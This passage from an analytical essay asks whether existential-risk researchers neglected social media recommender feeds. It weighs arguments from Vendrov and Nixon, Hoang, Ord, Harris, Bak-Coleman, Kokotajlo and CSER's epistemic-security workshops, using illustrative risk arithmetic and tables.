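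The figure for scale leaves out political effects and covers only how people feel while they are using the services. Vendrov and Nixon mentioned effects on social stability as a further, more speculative benefit but did not quantify them. Their opening paragraphs had listed political radicalization among the harms. In October 2021, after the AI-safety researcher Rohin Shah challenged the sources for that passage, they added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative". They said that their main argument did not strongly depend on it.

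That reply is correct, but without the political harms, the essay becomes a case for using feeds as a training ground for AI safety. People who want to make advanced AI safe could also work on that directly, as researchers mostly did. They developed their methods of learning from human feedback largely on language models, which soon had millions of users. The essay won a prize from the Forum, and a long post on the dangers of ideological fanaticism linked to it as recently as February 2026. But no research field like the one it proposed has developed within effective altruism.

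Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician who worked at the Swiss university EPFL and runs a popular French science channel on YouTube, made the most direct charge that the field had missed something. In a comment on Vendrov and Nixon's essay, he wrote that nearly everyone he had talked to in health care, education, the media and AI safety admitted, after about half an hour, that they had "overlooked the importance of aligning recommender systems". Agreement expressed to an enthusiast in person is weak evidence that he is right, but his remark is consistent with what the field published before 2017.

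Hoang thought the essay understated the scale of the problem. About 70 percent of views on YouTube came from its recommendations, and people watched more YouTube videos than they made Google searches. He was less worried about false news than about what he called "mute news", important subjects that get little attention because feeds promote other things. In August 2021, for example, the United Nations' climate panel released a major report while the footballer Lionel Messi was moving to Paris Saint-Germain, and many more people heard about Messi. Fact-checkers cannot correct this distortion, because every story in the feed may be true.

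Hoang also argued that effective altruists were being inconsistent. If they accepted the orthogonality thesis, they could not dismiss a powerful optimizer merely because its task was to pick videos. In 2020 he described recommender systems as probably the most sophisticated maximizing algorithms in existence, with more money and computing power behind them than the language model GPT-3. The comparison is now out of date, because language models have taken most of the industry's new investment since 2023. The orthogonality thesis also gives his charge of inconsistency only limited support. It allows a highly capable system to have a trivial goal, but it does not imply that a system with a trivial goal is highly capable. A program that can only rearrange videos has far fewer ways to do harm than the general-purpose machines Bostrom had in mind.

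Hoang was more pessimistic than Vendrov and Nixon about tractability, because content creators, some of them hostile, adapt to every change in a recommender system. In response, he co-founded Tournesol, a nonprofit project in which volunteers compare two YouTube videos and mark which one more people should see, and by how much. They can also compare the videos on reliability, clarity and other qualities. The software uses each volunteer's comparisons to score the videos, then combines the scores under a rule that limits how much any one account can affect the result. Without that limit, anyone with a few thousand fake accounts could decide which videos rank highest. Anyone can see the recommendations on the project's site or add them to YouTube's pages with a browser extension.

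Tournesol shows that a recommender system can run on people's considered judgments instead of their clicks. It has not shown that a large audience would prefer such a system, because its volunteers chose to take part and are a tiny share of YouTube's users. Hoang has held to his view, and in *La Dictature des algorithmes* (2024) he and the journalist Jean-Lou Fourquet called for democratic control over the algorithms that select information. In late 2024, supporters he had advised were still urging AI-safety researchers to take up the problem, but mainly those who expected superintelligent machines to be more than ten years away. Reforming YouTube would be slow, so people who expect such machines sooner have little reason to start.

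### Feeds as a risk factor

Supporters of the risk-factor argument only have to show that feeds make some catastrophe more likely, not that feeds are intelligent or resemble future AI. Ord gave the idea a mathematical form in *The Precipice*, published in March 2020. He borrowed the approach from public health, where researchers sort deaths by disease but also ask how many would be avoided if nobody smoked. He suggested asking how much existential risk would remain without a given condition that contributes to many separate dangers.

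Let X be an existential catastrophe and *f* the intensity of some condition F, such as tension between great powers. F is a risk factor if X is more probable when *f* is at its highest achievable level than when it is at its lowest. The amount of risk that F now contributes is the difference between two probabilities:

contribution of F = Pr(X | *f* at its present level) − Pr(X | *f* at its lowest achievable level)

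The vertical bar means "given that". A similar subtraction, using the highest achievable level instead of the lowest, gives the extra risk if the condition gets as bad as it can. Ord advised readers looking for risk factors to consider anything that puts stress on humanity or on its ability to make good decisions. Critics say roughly this about social media feeds.

The formula can make a modest influence look very important. Ord put the total existential risk for the coming century at 1 in 6, or 16.7 percent, as Wiblin and colleagues reported. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that feeds raise whatever risk there would otherwise be by a twentieth. Ord's figure is for a world that already has feeds, so the risk without them would be 15.9 percent, and feeds would add about 0.8 percentage points. Ord's figure for nuclear war was about 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 percentage points. On these assumptions,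 feeds would contribute about eight times as much existential risk as nuclear war, and not much less than war between great powers, to which he assigned at least one percentage point.

Nobody has measured that one-twentieth increase, and the result depends entirely on it. On Ord's figures, a 0.6 percent rise in the total would equal the risk from nuclear war. No study of social media could detect an effect that small on an event that has never happened. The same arithmetic would also rank bad schools, corruption or loneliness among the largest risks if somebody assumed that each raised the total by a few percent.

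The result also depends on which dangers feeds make worse. Ten of Ord's 16.7 points come from badly designed artificial intelligence, and about five more come from dangers he classed as unforeseen or "other". Feeds are most clearly connected to pandemics, climate change and nuclear war. Together with other environmental damage, these make up about 3.6 points, nearly all from engineered pandemics. A twentieth of that is about 0.2 points. This would still be twice Ord's figure for nuclear war, but the total reaches 0.8 only if feeds also make it harder for governments and companies to develop AI safely.

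Probabilities alone are also not enough to distinguish a cause from a symptom. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if one event makes another more probable, the second also makes the first more probable. A country with angry social media feeds may be more dangerous because of the feeds, or it may have angry feeds because its politics were already in trouble. Ord's subtraction is therefore useful only as a prediction of what would happen if somebody improved the feeds.

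The claim also has to be a prediction about social media's net effect, because feeds also carry health advice, disaster warnings and news that governments would like to suppress. *Existential risk factor*, the Forum's reference entry on the term, defines an "existential security factor" as anything that makes an existential catastrophe less likely. The same platform could be either a risk factor or a security factor, depending on the crisis.

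*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), presented at a conference in Oxford in August 2022, tried to replace the single assumed number with an account of causes. It traced paths from existing AI systems to the main dangers on Ord's list. Benjamin Bucknall had been an intern at the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam, and Shiri Dori-Hacohen ran a laboratory at the University of Connecticut that studied threats to reliable information. They wanted to connect researchers who studied AI's present harms with those who studied human extinction, two groups that seldom cited each other.

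In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's central path, recommender systems promote emotional and divisive posts because such posts hold attention. Voters become more polarized and less well informed. They elect representatives less willing to compromise, and legislatures then fail to pass laws against serious dangers, including existential risks. Voters who distrust their institutions are also easier targets for disinformation, which increases the distrust. Because this path weakens government in general, it is relevant to every catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also described more specific paths for most of them.

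| Catastrophe | Specific routes from present AI | Do any run through feeds? |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | False claims reduce vaccination and mask-wearing; AI tools help someone design a pathogen; rival states build biological weapons | Yes |
| Climate disaster | False claims prevent agreement on action; training AI models uses large amounts of energy | Yes |
| Nuclear war | An AI arms race and cyberattacks raise tension between states | No |
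| Badly designed advanced AI | Competing developers neglect safety | No |
| Lasting repressive regime | Governments use AI for surveillance | No |
| Asteroid or supervolcano | None | No |

The link to pandemics is the most convincing. COVID-19 had just shown that even a competent government needs people to stay at home, wear masks and accept vaccines, and conspiracy theories about all three had spread on social media. The link to nuclear war is the weakest because Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen never explained how social media would affect the risk. They named nuclear war early in the paper as a danger whose outcome public action could affect, but their section on nuclear weapons is about arms races and cyberattacks.

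Their map has no estimates of size, and they wrote that any comparison drawn from it would be "speculative at best". When they did compare the paths, they judged AI's effect on relations between states the most important for future research, since it contributed to five of the six dangers. They also left out almost all the ways in which AI might reduce existential risk. The paper therefore establishes a plausible path from social media feeds to at least two of the catastrophes the field already studied. A researcher in 2015 could have drawn most of the same map, which supports the charge that the field overlooked the question but gives much less support to the charge that it overlooked a large risk.

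### Damage that might last

The boldest critics think that social media feeds alone could ruin a civilization's prospects. *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary that Netflix released on 9 September 2020, brought this claim to about 38 million households in its first 28 days. Its main speaker was Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who had co-founded the Center for Humane Technology. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped develop virtual reality, predicted in the film that another twenty years on the same course would probably destroy civilization through willful ignorance.

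Harris made a more careful claim than the film's reputation suggests, saying that the existential threat was technology's ability to bring out the worst in society, not the technology itself. He went into more detail that December in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020; the second author is Keiran Harris, the show's producer). Tristan Harris compared the situation to environmental science forty or fifty years earlier, when some people studied coral reefs, others glaciers and others insects, and nobody had yet put the changes together. He saw shorter attention spans, loneliness, addiction, polarization and distrust as similarly connected symptoms, and called the whole "the climate change of culture". He traced them to a business that makes money by capturing attention and predicting behavior, and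 ranked the loss of a shared reality among the worst effects.

Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, sympathized with the film's conclusions but was not fully persuaded by its arguments. He offered a reason the market might not correct the problem, which is a better argument than most of those in the film. A user whose feed gives her false ideas about politics is barely harmed by them, because one vote rarely changes a result. The harm falls on everybody else, so she has no reason to leave the platform. A product can therefore harm society even though each of its users freely chooses it.

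Harris told critics who doubted the evidence that he was describing a direction, and did not want to argue over exactly how addictive one app was in one month. He compared his case to *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's film about global warming, which was right about the trend even though it got some of its timing wrong. But climate scientists could defend Gore with a century of temperature records, and Harris had no comparable data on trust or attention. A claim about a general direction is also very hard to refute if it doesn't depend on any particular measurement.

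He himself weakened the case that the harm was permanent. He told Wiblin that if his warnings now sounded exaggerated, it was partly because companies had reduced some of the worst effects over the previous two years, such as YouTube's promotion of highly partisan videos. Harm that a company can reduce in two years by changing its software is serious, but it is not the irreversible loss that Bostrom's definition requires.

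*Stewardship of global collective behavior*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2021, offered a theory of why the damage might nevertheless be hard to undo. Joseph Bak-Coleman wrote it with 16 co-authors, among them biologists, psychologists, climate scientists and a philosopher. He had studied the collective behavior of animals, such as how a school of fish avoids a predator without a leader. As a doctoral student he had published an essay, *The Ignorance of the Crowd* (Bak-Coleman, 2017), whose subtitle said that rapid changes in social networks "could lead to global collapse".

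Tech Policy Press' *Study of social media collective behavior should be a crisis discipline* quotes researchers who began with the small groups in which human social behavior evolved. People now belong to networks of billions, where a message can cross the world almost instantly without the distortions of word of mouth, and software selects much of what each person sees. The researchers described these changes as "drastic, opaque, effectively unregulated, and massive in scale". Engineers had made the changes to increase profit, and there was no reason to expect that they would also help people find the truth or act together.

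The argument for lasting harm comes from the study of complex systems. A lake can absorb polluted water for years with little visible change, then turn cloudy within a season and stay cloudy after the pollution stops. The University of Washington's *Communication technology study of collective behavior must be crisis discipline researchers argue* (2021) quotes Bak-Coleman's group as writing that disturbed systems tend to resist for a while and then undergo "catastrophic, sudden, and often irreversible changes". If societies behave like this, a lack of visible harm so far is not very reassuring, and waiting for proof is dangerous.

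They therefore wanted the study of collective behavior to become a "crisis discipline". The biologist Michael Soulé had used the term in 1985 for conservation biology, where researchers must often act before they understand the system they are trying to save. Bak-Coleman said in the university's announcement that if people had a decade or so to act on climate change, they had "far less time to sort out our social systems".

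The weakness is in applying findings about lakes and fish to societies. Ecologists have watched lakes cross such thresholds and know which measurements change beforehand. Nobody has identified a similar threshold for public knowledge, or shown that one exists. People in a society can also notice problems and pass laws to address them. "Irreversible" in ecology usually means hard to reverse within decades, whereas Bostrom called even a worldwide dark age endurable if it eventually ended. To meet his standard, feeds would have to do something like help establish a world government that could never be removed, or change what people want so thoroughly that nobody wished to repair the damage. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, came closer to that standard in 2019 when he described information warfare as an existential threat that could leave a world where truth no longer matters, but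 he did not show that such a world would last.

Bak-Coleman acknowledged the benefits of social media and did not claim to know the remedy for its harms. In an interview that Christian quoted in *Scientists Warn That Social Media Could Be a Threat to Civilization*, he praised the internet for giving marginalized people a voice, and in the same answer mentioned the genocide of the Rohingya and the attack on the American Capitol. When Cheong and Jones called for immediate cuts in the scale of social networks, Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom (2021) objected in *Reply to Cheong and Jones* that hasty restructuring might do more harm, because sudden shocks are a classic cause of cascading failure. They saw no reason to think that such cuts "would reduce the long tail of existential risk". They also doubted that scientists could solve the problem by speaking up together, since an unusually united scientific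 response to COVID-19 had failed to move many politicians and voters.

They wanted action before full understanding, but this caution meant that the main action they could recommend was research. The idea attracted some interest outside the field. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center held a workshop on it in November 2021, which Hong and Chandra (2021) described in *Social media as a crisis discipline*.

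Carl Bergstrom, the biologist who had written the reply with Bak-Coleman, made much the same case in a 2024 *Scientific American* essay with the evolutionary biologist C. Brandon Ogbunu. "Social Media Is Junk Food for Information Foragers" compares the appetite for news online to the appetite for sugar. Both appetites evolved when what they sought was scarce, and companies now exploit them. Bergstrom and Ogbunu again asked for a new science of collective behavior, so that society could manage its "existential threats". Their list of those threats includes pandemics and extinction, but also racism and food insecurity. Most existential-risk researchers would class the last two as grave injustices from which humanity can recover, so part of the disagreement over whether they missed an existential risk is about what counts as existential. The essay also argues that feeds do their worst damage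 by depriving people of the reliable information they need to deal with other dangers, which is the risk-factor argument again.

Harris now focuses mostly on artificial intelligence, which he sees as the main source of permanent danger. He cites social media as a precedent, a case in which society clearly saw a harmful incentive and left it in place. In a 2025 TED talk, he recalled warning about social media feeds from the same stage eight years earlier, and called what followed a preventable catastrophe.

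## The view that low priority was the right call

Existential-risk researchers have limited time and money, and work on social media feeds takes both away from pandemics and advanced AI. Someone can therefore think feeds do real harm and still think the field was right to leave them to others. Most people who argued this in writing did so in 2020 and 2021, after *The Social Dilemma* drew wide attention to the question.

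Daniel Kokotajlo, who studied risks from advanced AI, put the case most clearly. In the autumn of 2020, an organizer for effective altruists in the Netherlands asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether the community was neglecting the damage that social media algorithms did to democracy. Kokotajlo answered that the community was neglecting it and was right to do so. He called the problem important, tractable and neglected, and thought it definitely increased existential risk because it would make the dangers of AI harder to deal with. But he judged AI safety to be both more important and more neglected. He also expected remedies to be difficult, since someone would have to work out which regulations would help and then get them passed against opposition.

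He was not very confident in this ranking. He wanted a couple of effective altruists to investigate the subject seriously. He expected them to confirm his opinion, but saw a decent chance that they would change it. His position is hard to attack because he accepted most of what the critics say.

### No clear path to catastrophe

On 15 September 2020, six days after Netflix released the film, Barry Grimes asked the Forum's readers whether social media algorithms were an existential risk. One reader, who had not seen the film, replied that many of the effects it was said to describe were terrible, including harm to teenagers' mental health and help for white supremacist groups, but that none was an existential catastrophe. The reader asked for a concrete mechanism and suggested one possibility, that surveillance by technology companies might enable a dictatorship from which humanity never recovered.

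The first answer was that false information spreads six times faster than the truth, so democracies would find it harder and harder to agree on anything. That is a reason to worry about democracy, but it is far from a permanent loss. How fast a claim spreads also doesn't show how many people believe it. Another reader linked to studies suggesting that people had exaggerated the dangers of fake news and echo chambers.

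Two other readers tried to supply a mechanism, and both relied on more powerful AI. One listed features of feed algorithms that should worry AI-safety researchers: very few companies could afford the best ones, the software could choose posts for each of three billion people, the companies gained from planning far ahead, and outsiders would struggle to notice early failures. The other imagined algorithms slowly leading people to accept simpler versions of themselves that were easier to satisfy and govern, perhaps eventually with changes to their genes. This decline could meet Bostrom's definition, though the reader who imagined it was unsure, and no existing feed could cause it.

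Lê Nguyên Hoang used the thread to accuse effective altruists of inconsistency for fearing advanced AI but not recommender systems. A reader pointed out that a general AI could by definition do everything a recommender system can do and more, so the case for fearing it must be at least as strong.

The skeptics had the stronger case on direct paths. But existential-risk researchers do not require a direct path for every problem they study. They accept great-power war as a risk factor, and Pamlin and Armstrong included poverty and population growth in their survey. Hoang made a similar point in the thread, arguing that if feeds kept everyone's attention on political scandals during a pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19, governments would find the pandemic harder to control.

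A defender of low priority can reply that risk factors still have to be ranked, and that the evidence for war as a risk factor is much better. The Second World War led directly to the atomic bomb, and nobody can point to a comparable result from social media feeds. That is a good reason to rank great-power war higher, but not to leave feeds off the list.

### A crowded problem

By 2019 journalists, academics, regulators and the companies' own staff were working on the effects of social media. Vendrov and Nixon said the most serious objection to their proposal was that the problem was not neglected. A commenter on their essay asked what a skilled person would achieve by joining a company's recommendation team, since they would probably replace someone who already knew about the problem. The commenter offered to reconsider if a survey showed that people in the industry were unaware of the risks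 or too optimistic about them, but nobody in the discussion produced one.

Some of the best evidence that many people were already working on the problems with social media feeds comes from Tristan Harris, who wanted more to join them. In his December 2020 interview with Wiblin, he said that he had been one of perhaps five insiders speaking out when the film was made, and that there were now many more. By his account, Facebook had to triple its starting salaries as recruits became uneasy about working there. YouTube said it had cut its recommendations of conspiracy theories and similar videos by 70 to 80 percent. Twitter had banned political advertising, and Apple had added a tool for tracking screen time to more than a billion devices. Andrew Yang had promised a department for the "attention economy" when he ran for president. A few dozen effective altruists would have added little to pressure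 on that scale.

The AI-safety researcher Rohin Shah asked why altruists should expect to do better than the companies' employees. He thought they would have an advantage only where a company's profits conflicted with the public good. Ted Sanders, the engineer who worked on Netflix's recommendations, doubted that his employer had such a conflict. Netflix earned money from subscriptions, not viewing time, so it had a reason to give people what they thought was worth paying for. His argument is plausible for Netflix but much weaker for Facebook or YouTube, where advertisers pay for users' attention. It also doesn't account for harm to people other than the subscriber.

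A better reply to the crowding argument is that a crowded debate can have very few researchers in it. Harris complained that the companies had a monopoly on experiments. Only a handful of long-serving employees knew which changes to the feeds a company had already tried and what had gone wrong. He compared the situation to an oil company owning every station that measures carbon dioxide. But the monopoly also counts against sending more people, because newcomers without the companies' data would only have added to the crowded debate.

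Crowding cannot excuse the field's silence before 2016. Few people were working on the subject when Pariser and the World Economic Forum published their warnings, and by the field's own standards, that neglect was a reason to look harder. The best defense is that neglectedness matters only for problems that are also large and solvable, but the field's surveys contain no sign that anyone had applied those tests to social media feeds.

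### Changes that could do harm

Shah's main objection was what he called "sign uncertainty": nobody could tell whether a given change to a feed would have a positive or a negative effect. Feeds reach billions of people, so it is tempting to assume that any work on them must be valuable. The expected value of a change is

chance that it helps × benefit − chance that it harms × damage

If the possible benefit and damage are equal, a change with a 50 percent chance of helping is worth nothing on average, however many people it reaches. With a 60 percent chance, it is worth only a fifth of the possible benefit. Shah was not sure that feeds caused a major problem. He thought that without a specific problem to fix, reformers would have little idea whether a change was more likely to help or to harm.

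Ivan Vendrov replied that some changes would be good whether or not feeds were doing much harm now. A company could train its software on users' considered judgments, let users say in plain language what they wanted, or open its systems to outside researchers. Shah described ways in which each could go wrong:

- A company might collect thousands of considered judgments and still have too few. Its model could learn that it is good to encourage people to do what they want, and then recommend posts encouraging suicide.
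- Users asked to reflect might reject everything frivolous, and the feed could become so dull that people stopped using it.
- People might use plain-language requests to find endless examples of their opponents behaving badly, and become more polarized than before.
- Researchers allowed to inspect the software would find biases, since every algorithm is biased by some measure. The scandal could force the company to drop recommendations altogether.

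Another commenter suggested ranking posts by whether they bridged political divides. Shah answered that political news nearly always divides people, so such a feed might stop showing it and leave the public ignorant.

Vendrov and Nixon had raised similar concerns in their essay. Software that can reduce anger could also be used to increase it. A feed that filtered out anger would also suppress justified anger, such as the response to a genocide or to the government's failures over Hurricane Katrina. They also feared that well-behaved feeds would make people too trusting of AI in general.

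These cases are hypothetical, but Harris described a real one in his interview with Wiblin. Partly in response to critics like him, Facebook had replaced engagement as its main target with a measure called "meaningful social interactions". As he understood it, the new formula favored posts likely to start activity among friends of friends. Several European political parties then complained to the company that fewer people were seeing their policy documents, while their most polarizing posts were doing better. Harris saw similar dilemmas elsewhere. Publishing a ranking algorithm would let outsiders check it for bias, but would also help people manipulate it. Encrypting private groups protects members' privacy but prevents moderators from seeing what extremists say in them.

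Wiblin told Harris that he had "no idea" what he wanted the companies to do. With climate change he at least knew which technologies to promote. He was also more nervous about politicians than about profit-seeking companies, because officials with power over feeds might use it to favor their own side, and sooner or later a bad government would inherit that power. Harris proposed making platforms legally responsible for acting in users' interests, as doctors and lawyers are. Wiblin doubted that anyone could define those interests well enough to enforce such a law.

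This is the strongest of the arguments for low priority, but it applies much better to ambitious redesigns than to small changes. Harris mentioned that WhatsApp had cut the number of people a user could forward a message to at once from about 200 to five. Twitter had begun prompting people to add a comment before reposting, and he believed this had reduced reposting by about a quarter. Measures like these slow true and false messages alike, and a company can easily reverse them if they do harm.

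Uncertainty about whether an effect is good or bad is also a reason to study it, and people in the field have accepted such uncertainty elsewhere. Many have worried that AI-safety research could speed up the development of dangerous systems, yet they kept funding it. They can fairly answer that advanced AI has higher stakes, so it is worth more effort to find out which work helps. But the argument for giving social media low priority then depends mostly on its lower stakes rather than on the uncertainty.

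Some people in the field have since returned to the idea. In *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, Griffith discusses a design sketch from Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how society can prepare for advanced AI. The sketch describes a recommender system that favors what users would still be glad to have seen days or weeks later, which is close to Vendrov's first suggestion. Griffith says he built a system of this kind about twelve years earlier.

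### Earlier alarms about new media

Wiblin also asked Harris whether the alarm over feeds was a moral panic. People had once blamed arcade games for violence among children, and bicycles for letting young people escape to other towns and mix with strangers. Wiblin thought critics often compared social media with an ideal world in which citizens formed their views by careful reflection, when the real alternative included sensational tabloids, television dramas that cut to advertisements on a cliffhanger, and friends who all voted the same way.

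Wiblin was also not sure that ranking software was to blame for the spread of conspiracy theories. The internet lets people with any unusual interest find one another, and he thought effective altruism could not have existed without it. WhatsApp has no ranked feed, yet false rumors on it have contributed to killings in India. Australians use much the same platforms as Americans, but they did not seem to him much angrier about politics than ten or fifteen years earlier.

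Harris answered that feeds amplify divisions that already exist, so a country with two hostile parties would suffer sooner than one with milder politics. He also thought it mattered that Facebook found members for extreme groups. According to internal research that *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2020, 64 percent of joins to these groups came from Facebook's own recommendations. This is better evidence than most of what he offered, though it does not show how many of those people would have joined anyway. He added that YouTube had recommended the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones's videos 15 billion times, but when Wiblin asked how many recommendations YouTube had made in total, Harris could not say.

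Wiblin was cautious because in 2015 and 2016 he had shared early studies linking social media to unhappiness, and later research seemed to find effects closer to zero. The psychologist Candice Odgers told Scientific American that one careful analysis of young people's well-being did not justify "the current levels of panic and fear". Neither was talking about political effects, but the episode shows how easily people can accept a plausible worry before the evidence supports it.

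Some earlier warnings about new media were right, so history doesn't settle the matter. Wiblin and Harris note in their introduction that historians think the printing press probably helped cause Europe's religious wars, and that radio helped Hitler and Stalin stay in power. A defender of low priority can reply that Europe recovered from its religious wars, so even a correct warning about a new medium may concern a temporary harm. Radio is harder to dismiss this way. If it strengthened Hitler, it contributed to the war that produced the atomic bomb, which would make it a risk factor for existential catastrophe.

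Existential-risk researchers are also badly placed to use this argument, because their field rests on the belief that some new technologies are dangerous even though people have survived all the earlier ones. If past fears about bicycles were a good reason to dismiss warnings about feeds, they would also be a good reason to dismiss warnings about AI. The history of false alarms does justify asking for specific mechanisms and measurements, which the critics of feeds were slow to provide.

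### Which assumptions decide the ranking

The previous section's illustration assumed that feeds raise existential risk by a twentieth, which made them appear eight times as dangerous as nuclear war. If they instead raise it by 0.1 percent, Ord's total of 16.67 percent would be 16.65 percent without them. Feeds would then contribute about 0.017 percentage points, a sixth of his estimate for nuclear war. That is still more than the 0.01 points he gave to all natural dangers together, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, which most of the field's surveys cover.

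A fair comparison also has to include crowding and tractability. A rough formula for the value of one more worker is

risk contributed × share removed by doubling the workforce ÷ present workforce

Ord estimates the existential risk from AI at 10 percent. Vendrov and Nixon cite a 2017 estimate by 80,000 Hours that doubling annual spending on AI safety, then $10 million, would reduce that risk by about 1 percent of its size. If a worker costs $100,000 a year, $10 million pays for 100 workers, so one more would reduce the risk by 10 × 0.01 ÷ 100, or 0.001 percentage points.

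Vendrov and Nixon estimated that about 100 people were working on the problem with feeds and that twice as many could largely solve it. The table below starts from these favorable estimates, with "largely solve" defined as removing half the harm. Political harm may be harder to reduce than the harm to users they had in mind. One commenter objected that this was a political problem, not a research problem, because the algorithms already did what their makers wanted. The less favorable rows therefore assume that doubling the workforce would remove only 5 percent of the harm, or that 2,000 people were already working on it. The larger workforce is plausible if it includes everyone whose job touches on the problem, since Vendrov and Nixon estimated that thousands of people build recommender systems.

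| Increase in total risk from feeds | Present workforce | Share removed by doubling it | Value of one more worker, compared with AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 50% | 4 times as much |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50% | one twelfth |
| 5% | 2,000 | 50% | one fifth |
| 5% | 100 | 5% | two fifths |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 5% | 1/2,400 |

Feeds rank above AI safety only in the top row, and changing any one of the three assumptions puts them below it. The size of the effect matters most, since lowering it from 5 percent to 0.1 percent divides the result by nearly 50. Even with the favorable figures for workforce and tractability, feeds would have to raise total existential risk by about 1.2 percent to match AI safety. No study could determine whether the true figure is above or below that.

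The calculation looks different for the years before 2016, when very few people worked on either problem. If about as many people worked on one as on the other, crowding doesn't affect the ranking, which then depends on how much harm feeds do and how easily anyone could reduce it. Low priority could still have been correct, but not because other people were already dealing with the problem.

The top and bottom rows of the table differ by a factor of nearly 10,000. When the uncertainty is that large, it is cheap to pay two or three people for a year to reduce it, which is roughly what Kokotajlo recommended. Wiblin made a similar request at the end of the podcast, asking listeners to find out whether conspiracy theories had more influence than in the past and whether recommendation algorithms were the cause. He thought anyone considering a career in the area should look into that evidence first.

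## Epistemic security: the Cambridge work and what followed

Researchers in Cambridge started with a crisis rather than with social media, and asked whether a democratic society could still inform itself and act together. In this view, social media feeds are one of many influences on that ability, along with propaganda, distrust of officials and the decline of local newspapers. Someone who holds this view can agree with the critics that existential-risk researchers overlooked something important, and with the skeptics that social media did not belong on a list of the gravest dangers.

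Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Owen Cotton-Barratt on epistemic systems & layers of defence*, provide a way to see why this ability might matter so much. Cotton-Barratt, who led the 2016 survey of global catastrophic risks, divides the path to extinction into three stages:

chance of extinction = chance that a disaster starts × chance that it then grows to a global scale × chance that it then kills everyone

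Halving any one of these chances halves the total, whatever the other two are. A weakness that affects several stages also compounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a badly informed public makes each of the last two stages 50% more likely. The total then rises by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. If governments also become worse at spotting disasters before they start, making the first stage 50% more likely too, the factor is nearly 3.4.

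### The workshops

CSER, the Cambridge centre, came to the subject through artificial intelligence. Shahar Avin, a researcher there, was a joint lead author of the February 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. That October he led the first in a series of workshops on "epistemic security" with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report* describes the workshops' subject as the effect of machine learning on information campaigns and propaganda. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), a research agency of the British Ministry of Defence, joined as a partner.

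CSER had expected to publish the results of its 2018 workshops in 2019, but the report on epistemic security came out on 14 October 2020, during the pandemic and about three weeks before an American presidential election. Publication dates therefore make the field seem to have started on the subject up to two years later than it did. But CSER's 2018 description of the workshops does not mention social media feeds, which suggests that the organizers came to them as the work widened.

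*Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger et al., 2020) calls a society epistemically secure if it reliably averts threats to the processes by which people produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information. Elizabeth Seger, then a doctoral student in the philosophy of science at Cambridge, led the project and wrote the paper with Avin, Gavin Pearson, Mark Briers, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Helena Bacon. Because their definition concerns processes rather than beliefs, a society could be secure in this sense even if many of its members believed false things, provided it could find and correct the errors that mattered.

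The organizers and participants developed six hypothetical crises, which CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis* lists:

- a global health crisis
- the character assassination of a public figure
- a fake news campaign by a state
- an economic collapse
- xenophobic ethnic cleansing
- "epistemic babble", in which most people can no longer tell truth from fiction presented as truth

These scenarios differ enormously in scale, and none would be an existential catastrophe as described. Most are crises of the kind that social media's critics were already discussing. CSER added a method for studying them side by side. For each scenario, the participants identified the groups involved, looked for weak points in how information was produced and exchanged, worked out how someone might exploit them, and considered possible responses.

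### The health crisis, step by step

The participants recorded each scenario on a map of who affects whom. On the map of the health crisis, red marks adversaries, blue marks groups trying to contain the crisis, and green marks the public and other affected groups. Yellow marks the places where someone could intervene. *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (2026), from the newsletter distillations/constellations, summarizes this scenario as a pandemic in which speculation about the disease's origin and widespread disinformation put extra strain on health services.

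The simplified table below illustrates how such a map works, with details drawn from the kinds of false claims that circulated about COVID-19.

| Step | Actor | What happens | Possible intervention (yellow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adversary (red) | Spreads a story that officials released the disease deliberately | Make it costlier to run thousands of fake accounts |
| 2 | Public (green) | Some people stop trusting the health authority | Have doctors whom they already trust answer the story |
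| 3 | Health authority (blue) | Recommends masks, but fewer people wear them | Publish the evidence, including its limits |
| 4 | Public (green) | More people fall ill, and some buy useless cures | Help people recognize reliable medical sources |
| 5 | Hospitals (blue) | Run short of beds | Hold spare capacity |
| 6 | Adversary (red) | Presents the shortage as proof of the original story | Watch for new rumors and respond early |

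Step 6 leads back to step 2, so the damage grows with each round. A list of separate threats would leave out this loop and the ways a remedy can backfire. If the health authority has the story removed from social media, people who already distrust the authority may take the removal as evidence of a cover-up. In its account of COVID-19, CSER blames the loss of trust in health authorities partly on the silencing of important sources, as well as on false claims.

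However, the arrows on such a map don't show how large each effect is. A reader can't tell whether the false story stops one person in a thousand from wearing a mask or one in five. Only surveys and experiments can measure what misinformation did during the pandemic. Without those measurements, researchers can use the map to identify possible places to intervene, but not to determine which intervention would save the most lives.

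### Four weaknesses and seven recommendations

Four weaknesses recurred in the scenarios. Adversaries can interfere with a society's decisions more easily than before, and so can "blunderers", who do it by accident. There is so much information that people's attention is spread thin. This makes it hard to reach everyone with an essential message, and it rewards publishers for being striking instead of accurate. Insular communities that reject unwelcome information form quickly and persist. Finally, software that writes or selects information makes it harder to judge where a claim came from and whether to trust it.

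Feed algorithms bear on all four. They appear by name only in the last, next to systems that generate text, but critics of engagement optimization describe the same trade-off between truth and attention. Seger and her co-authors did not try to estimate how much feeds contributed to any of the weaknesses.

They made seven recommendations, for which CSER gave some examples.

| Recommendation | Example or detail |
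|---|---|
| Make it costlier to spread false information | Penalties for knowingly spreading falsehoods; fines for information organizations that skip minimum fact-checking |
| Help people identify trustworthy sources | Certification for publishers that do all they practicably can to be accurate |
| Promote reliable information more strongly than unreliable information | Methods borrowed from scientific replication, journalism and courts |
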